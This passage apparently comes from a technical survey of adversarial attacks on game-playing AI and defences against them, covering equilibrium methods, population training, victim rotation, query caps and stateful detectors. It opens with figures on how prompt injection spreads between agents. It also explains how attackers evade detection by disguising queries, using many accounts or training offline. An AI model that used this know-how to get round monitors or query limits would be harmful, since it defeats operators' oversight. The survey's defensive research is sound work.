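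Whether such an injection spreads depends on the failure rate and how many agents read each copy. An injection that worked on 3.77% of the agents that read it would keep spreading only if each affected agent exposed more than about 27 others on average. At 0.21%, the number would be about 480. A model that sometimes fails can therefore still stop an outbreak if its agents don't write to too many others.

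## Equilibrium training, changing victims and limits on queries

An adversary succeeds only if the victim has a weakness, keeps it while the adversary trains, and plays enough games for the adversary to find it. Developers can try to remove the weakness by training the victim towards an equilibrium, change the victim during the attack, or limit what an attacker can learn from the victim.

### What an equilibrium policy guarantees

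Adversarial training corrects weaknesses after someone has found them, but a policy at equilibrium would have no weaknesses to exploit. In a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can average more than the game's value against such a policy, and that value is zero if the players take each side equally often. An attacker could then do no better than break even on average, however long it trained and even if it had the victim's weights, although it would still win some games.

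The guarantee doesn't cover every setting with opponents. With three players, two can change their play in ways that hurt the third. On a road, a driver willing to crash can harm even a perfect driver.

The guarantee also applies only to the game the developer trained on, so it may not hold if the rules change. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studied an attacker who controls the environment and removes some of a program's legal actions. In Leduc poker, a program trained with a method designed to approach equilibrium went from roughly breaking even to losing 1.58 per hand. This attacker has more power than one who only controls an opponent.

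An equilibrium policy also wins less than it could against weak players, because it doesn't adjust to their mistakes. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker program to exploit such mistakes and report that it did no worse against equilibrium opponents. That doesn't show the program is safe from an adversary. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws paper also breaks even against an equilibrium opponent, but loses every game to one who always throws scissors.

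### Counterfactual regret minimisation

When players have hidden information or move at the same time, good play usually requires randomness, and ordinary self-play tends to cycle. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) describes counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) as the gold standard for games small enough to store in a table.

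In CFR, a program plays both sides and keeps a score for every action in every *information state*. An information state is everything a player knows when making a decision, such as its own cards and the betting so far. The score is the action's *regret*, the total amount the program would have gained by choosing that action instead of following its policy:

R(I, a) = Σ_t [v_t(I, a) − v_t(I)]

Here v_t(I, a) is the value of playing action a in information state I during round t, and v_t(I) is the value of the policy the program used in that round. Both are weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent's choices lead to I. In the next round, the program chooses among the actions with positive regret, playing each with probability proportional to its regret.

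Suppose the program throws rock against paper and loses a point. Scissors would have won a point, so its regret is 2, and paper would have drawn, so its regret is 1. The program next throws scissors two thirds of the time and paper one third. Its policy keeps shifting from round to round, but in a two-player zero-sum game the average policy over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. The developer has to deploy that average because the latest policy may still be easy to exploit.

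CFR can find weaknesses that self-play misses, because each round of basic CFR covers the whole game, including moves that neither side currently makes. If a strange move would beat the program, the opponent's regret for not playing it grows until the opponent tries it.

Because CFR covers the whole game, it is also impractical for large games. Developers can merge similar situations, but doing so left large weaknesses in the poker bots that Lisý and Bowling tested. They can also replace the table with a neural network, as in Deep CFR. *BluffJAX* (2026) reports that Deep CFR came close to equilibrium after 100 rounds of Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, but struggled in Leduc, which uses six. According to Rudolph and colleagues, some neural versions learn from sampled games and have to correct for how likely each sample was, which makes the training signal very noisy.

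### The method behind DeepNash

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program called DeepNash to play it. They considered minimising exploitability directly, but that would have meant estimating a best response throughout training, which is infeasible in a game with about 10⁵³⁵ states.

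DeepNash instead changes the reward so that learning settles down. Each player has a reference policy, and its reward becomes

r − η · log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) + η · log(π′(b) / π′_ref(b))

The first term, r, is the ordinary reward. The player chooses action a with policy π, and its opponent chooses b with policy π′. A player loses reward for choosing an action more often than its reference policy would, and gains reward when its opponent does the same. The constant η sets the strength of this effect.

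While the reference policies stay fixed, learning converges to a single pair of policies. These become the new reference policies, and the process repeats. Perolat and colleagues illustrate this process with matching pennies, where one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. At equilibrium, both players show heads half the time. Starting from reference policies that show heads 99.9% of the time, the first round settles at 89.6% for one player and 26.3% for the other. Later rounds bring both closer to 50%.

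Researchers have proved that the idealised process reaches an equilibrium. DeepNash only approximates that process, with a neural network trained on sampled games for a limited time. It also discards very unlikely actions to avoid blunders, which takes it further from the process in the proof.

Specialised equilibrium algorithms may matter less than this history suggests. Rudolph and colleagues calculated exact exploitability for five games with millions of information states each, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. In 7,000 training runs, neither DeepNash's algorithm nor methods based on CFR or populations outperformed standard reinforcement learning with well-chosen settings, including a strong reward for randomness. The runs stopped at 10 million steps and used one version of each specialised method, so longer training or other versions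 might change the ranking.

Regularised training mainly prevents learning from cycling through the same strategies. KataGo's mistake about ring-shaped groups seems to come instead from its network misjudging positions that rarely appear in training. Go has no hidden information, so a perfect player wouldn't need to randomise. Regularised training might therefore leave a Go program with the same weakness.

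### Recent results in poker and Stratego

In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) trained a no-limit hold'em program by regularised self-play for four days. The program can choose any bet size, so an opponent can't confuse it simply by betting an amount missing from a fixed list. Over 900,000 hands against the poker bot Slumbot, it won 0.0135 big blinds per hand, with a margin of error of 0.0367, so the two were about equal.

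A program that plays as well as Slumbot may still be highly exploitable, because an earlier Slumbot lost 3.76 big blinds per hand to local best response, the poker-specific search described earlier. Kubíček and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their program and report a value of −1622.7, but their main text doesn't give the unit or specify whose winnings it measures. Suppose the unit is thousandths of a big blind per hand. If the value is the adversary's result, the adversary lost heavily and the test doesn't establish any weakness. If it is the program's result, the program lost about 1.6 big blinds per hand, more than twice what it would lose by folding every hand.

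*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) measured how exploitable Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, was by training adversaries against frozen versions of it. The adversary's reward fell to about 0.25 units per round against the more advanced versions. Training had made Solly harder to exploit, but a better adversary might earn more.

For Stratego, nobody appears to have published an exploitability figure for a leading program, so the evidence comes from games against people. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on an online platform in 2022. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that its opponents didn't know they were playing a bot or that its strategy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for exploits. In a demonstration at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games against people and lost 9.

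Sokota and colleagues gave their own program, Ataraxos, a harder test. Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played 20 games against it over three weeks. They told him that it would not adapt to his play, and paid him extra for wins and draws. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. It cost less than $8,000 to train, and they estimate that DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million.

This is better evidence of robustness than ordinary competition, since Niemeijer had time and a reason to look for a repeatable weakness. But 20 games is very little practice for an adversary, and professionals had used KataGo for years without anyone exploiting its ring weakness. Sokota and colleagues also found that reducing the regularisation too quickly produced rapid early gains but often left the program easy to exploit.

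### Training against a population

A developer can also train the victim against many opponents, so that it can't specialise against one. One systematic method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a collection of policies, measures how each does against the others, and calculates the equilibrium mixture of the collection. It then trains a best response to that mixture, adds that response to the collection and repeats.

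In rock-paper-scissors, if the collection contains only rock, training adds paper, which beats it. The best mixture of rock and paper is all paper, so training adds scissors next. Once the collection contains all three throws, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time, and no new policy can beat it. Larger games need many more additions, each requiring a full reinforcement learning run. A new neural network policy is also only an approximate best response, so training may miss a strategy that an attacker later finds.

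Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested a simpler version as a defence against adversarial policies. They alternated between training a victim against a group of opponents and training the opponents against the victim. They then froze the victim and trained new adversaries against it for up to twice as many steps as the victim had trained.

In Laser Tag, where two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam, adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform a victim trained by self-play. With enough training, adversaries on average also outperformed victims trained with 80 opponents, but this took almost twice as long. This defence used 81 times as much computation as self-play because all 80 opponents had to train too.

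The comparison with self-play is less clear over longer attacks. Some self-play victims were already hard to exploit, and adversaries attacking self-play victims did worse on average after 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training these adversaries was unstable.

Their other game, Simple Push, needed far fewer opponents. One player knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other has to work it out. Training with two opponents gave about as much protection as training with 16, probably because the game has only a few broad strategies. The attack failed in this game until the researchers added a channel for sending meaningless messages, which a perfect player would ignore.

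Go is a difficult case if the number of opponents needed depends on the variety of strategies. The victim trained against a growing series of adversaries over the nine rounds of attack and defence described earlier, but attacks using new kinds of ring still beat it.

### A provable defence and its assumptions

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, prove that a form of adversarial training finds the most robust victim policy. In each round, the attacker finds a best response to the current victim, and the victim then takes one small learning step against it. This way, the victim always learns from its worst opponent instead of an outdated one. A version that needs less computation trains both at once, with the attacker learning much faster.

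According to the theorem, after enough rounds, the victim's average exploitability during training is within any chosen margin δ of the lowest possible. The number of rounds needed grows polynomially with 1/δ, the numbers of states and actions, and the effective length of the game. It also depends on a "mismatch coefficient", which measures how hard it is to reach important states from the starting positions.

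The proof assumes that the victim stores a separate probability for every action in every state. A neural network shares its weights across states, so correcting its play in one position can change its play in others. The polynomial bound isn't useful in practice for a game with as many positions as Go. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the victim wins, because even the most robust policy can lose if the game favors the attacker.

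Liu and colleagues allow for an attacker who only partly controls the other player. At each step, the attacker chooses that player's action with probability ε, and the player otherwise behaves normally. The victim's total reward can then change by at most 2ε / (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the total reward can never exceed 100. The bound already reaches 100 at ε = 0.005, so it is uninformative for an attacker who controls more than one step in 200.

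In Kuhn poker, where the researchers could calculate exact best responses, the version of the method with a full best response reached the lowest exploitability. In simulated robot sumo, new attackers did worse against victims trained with the faster-attacker version than against those trained by self-play or fictitious play, though this result gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

### Updating and rotating the victim

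The attack assumes that the victim stays fixed, so when the victim changes, some of what the adversary has learned may become wrong. The adversary then has to retrain, possibly while the victim changes again.

Updating a model defends against an attack only if the update changes the weakness being exploited. KataGo's networks kept misjudging large rings of stones through years of updates, and even after its developers trained it on ring positions, an attacker could adapt an old adversary with little compute. Frequent updates also risk introducing untested changes, which Gong and colleagues warn about in self-driving cars.

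A victim that randomises its play is still a fixed target, because the adversary learns what works on average. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports training exploiters against a randomised agent for the strategy game Diplomacy. The agent used an independent random sample in each test, so the exploiters could prepare only for its average behaviour.

An operator can also keep several versions and choose one at random for each game. Suppose it chooses version πᵢ with probability wᵢ. The adversary then faces a fixed mixture, in which the choice of version is simply a hidden part of the state. Its best possible score obeys

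max over πα of Σᵢ wᵢ · u(πα, πᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ · [max over πα of u(πα, πᵢ)]

The left side is the most that one adversary can score against the mixture. The right side is the average score when each version faces the adversary that does best against it. A rotating victim is therefore no more exploitable than its versions are on average, though the most robust version alone might still be safer than the mixture.

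An adversary can score 1 point per game against a bot that always throws rock, one that always throws paper, or one that always throws scissors. If the operator secretly picks one of these three bots at random before every game, no adversary can average more than 0. But if the operator keeps each bot for ten games, the adversary can identify it from its first throw and win the other nine.

Rotation therefore works best when the versions have different weaknesses and the attacker can't tell them apart in time. A long Go game gives an adversary many moves from which to recognise the version it is playing. If every version misjudges rings of stones, the adversary can exploit that weakness without knowing which version it faces. An attacker can also learn which attacks suit which version, as happened in the GPT-Red experiments.

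No published experiment appears to measure how rotating or regularly updating the victim affects the training of an adversarial policy. The closest result comes from Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego. Niemeijer first played 50 games against Ataraxos without search and scored 45%, counting draws as half. He then played 50 against a version with search and scored 33%, although both versions arranged their pieces in the same way and he had already studied the first. His lower score could be due to the change of opponent, the second version's greater strength, or both.

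### Hiding probabilities and capping games

An operator can stop returning probabilities and show only moves or answers. This would have prevented Wang and colleagues from using KataGo's probabilities in their adversary's search, but the robot adversaries needed only the victim's actions. Attackers can also train an imitation of the victim. Hiding probabilities makes attacks take more work but doesn't remove the weaknesses they exploit.

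A cap on games restricts all kinds of training. Suppose a server allows each account 100 games a day. The passing adversary trained on about 92,000 games, which would take one account two and a half years. The ring adversary trained on about a million games, which would take 27 years. The StarCraft II bystanders needed at least 2 million episodes, or 55 years. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could play all of these games in about a month, so the cap's effectiveness depends on how well the operator controls the creation of new accounts.

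These figures understate what the Go attack would need from a closed service. The adversary also queried KataGo's network on positions it simulated during its search, so a limit on network queries would stop it sooner than a limit on games.

Czempin and Gleave suggest combining population training with caps on queries. Doubling the time it takes to exploit a victim is a modest gain if the attacker can train indefinitely, but it may be enough if an API limits the attacker's games. Caps can also help with language models, where an attacker may succeed simply by trying many times.

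### Detecting suspicious sequences of queries

An operator can also look for signs that someone is preparing an attack. Chen, Carlini and Wagner did this for image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Attackers of these models often send long series of nearly identical images to find out which small changes affect the output.

Their detector stores each account's recent queries in a compressed form that places similar-looking images close together. For every new image, it calculates the average distance to the 50 nearest earlier ones. If this distance is too small, the operator closes the account. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images. They measured the burden on the attacker by the number of accounts it would lose.

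In tests on a classifier of small colour images, two existing attacks both eventually succeeded every time. One used 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections, and the other used 14,720 and triggered 288. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier images. The detector didn't make the classifier any harder to fool, but the attacker would have needed hundreds of accounts to produce a single misleading image.

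Attackers can disguise the similarity between their queries. When Chen and colleagues tested this against their own detector, the successful attacks still triggered at least 100 detections on average. They also found some evidence that detection is harder when the classifier returns scores as well as labels, which is another reason to hide the scores.

Later work has found this defence less secure. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) argues that detectors that rely only on similarity must ignore all but very close matches to avoid false alarms, which adaptive attackers can exploit. The paper's detector also tracks how the classifier's scores change over time. In tests that mixed ordinary and malicious queries, it had a true positive rate of 1.00 and a false positive rate of 0.06, compared with 0.97 and 0.42 for another leading detector.

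A false positive rate of 0.06 may still be too high. If that rate applied to accounts and one account in 1,000 belonged to an attacker, the detector would flag about 60 innocent accounts for every attacker. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these detectors can catch at a given false positive rate.

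It isn't clear how well such detectors would work against adversarial policies, because ordinary Go games also begin with similar positions and an adversary in training may look like a beginner who keeps playing. An operator could look for unusual play instead, but Liu and colleagues trained robot adversaries that won as often as unrestricted ones while keeping the victim's observations much closer to normal.

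### Attacks that need little access to the target

Limits on queries can't stop an attacker who practises on a private copy of the target or on a similar open program. Chen and colleagues state that their detector can't catch attacks prepared entirely offline.

Even an attack that rarely transfers, like the ring adversary's against Leela Zero, can succeed within a modest query limit if the attacker keeps trying. A person who has learned the strategy needs even fewer games, as Pelrine showed against a public KataGo bot. Query limits are therefore most useful for closed systems that differ from anything an attacker can run, and they lose most of their value once someone publishes a strategy that people can follow.

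| Defence | Condition it aims to remove | Cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | A weakness to exploit | Computation and storage for every information state | Provably approaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but the neural version in *BluffJAX* struggled in Leduc poker |
| Regularised self-play | A weakness to exploit | Careful tuning, and no exact check in large games | Ataraxos lost 1 of 20 games to a champion who knew it wouldn't adapt (Sokota and colleagues) |
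| Population training | A weakness to exploit | 81 times the computation with 80 opponents | Adversaries needed almost twice as long in Laser Tag, but eventually won (Czempin and Gleave) |
| Provable adversarial training | A weakness to exploit | Repeated best responses, and a proof that excludes neural networks | Lowest exploitability among the methods compared in Kuhn poker (Liu and colleagues) |
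| Updates | A fixed target | Testing every new version | No direct test; a KataGo adversary caught up using 0.7% of the victim's training computation |
| Randomised play or rotation | A predictable target | Running several versions, and possibly weaker play | No direct test; the adversary can train against the whole mixture |
| Hiding probabilities | Detailed feedback | Less information for legitimate users | Robot adversaries succeeded without them |
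| Caps on games or queries | Enough practice | Inconvenience for heavy users, and checks on new accounts | No direct test; the ring adversary needed about a million games |
| Detecting query sequences | Unnoticed practice | Stored queries and false alarms | Hundreds of accounts lost per successful image attack (Chen and colleagues) |
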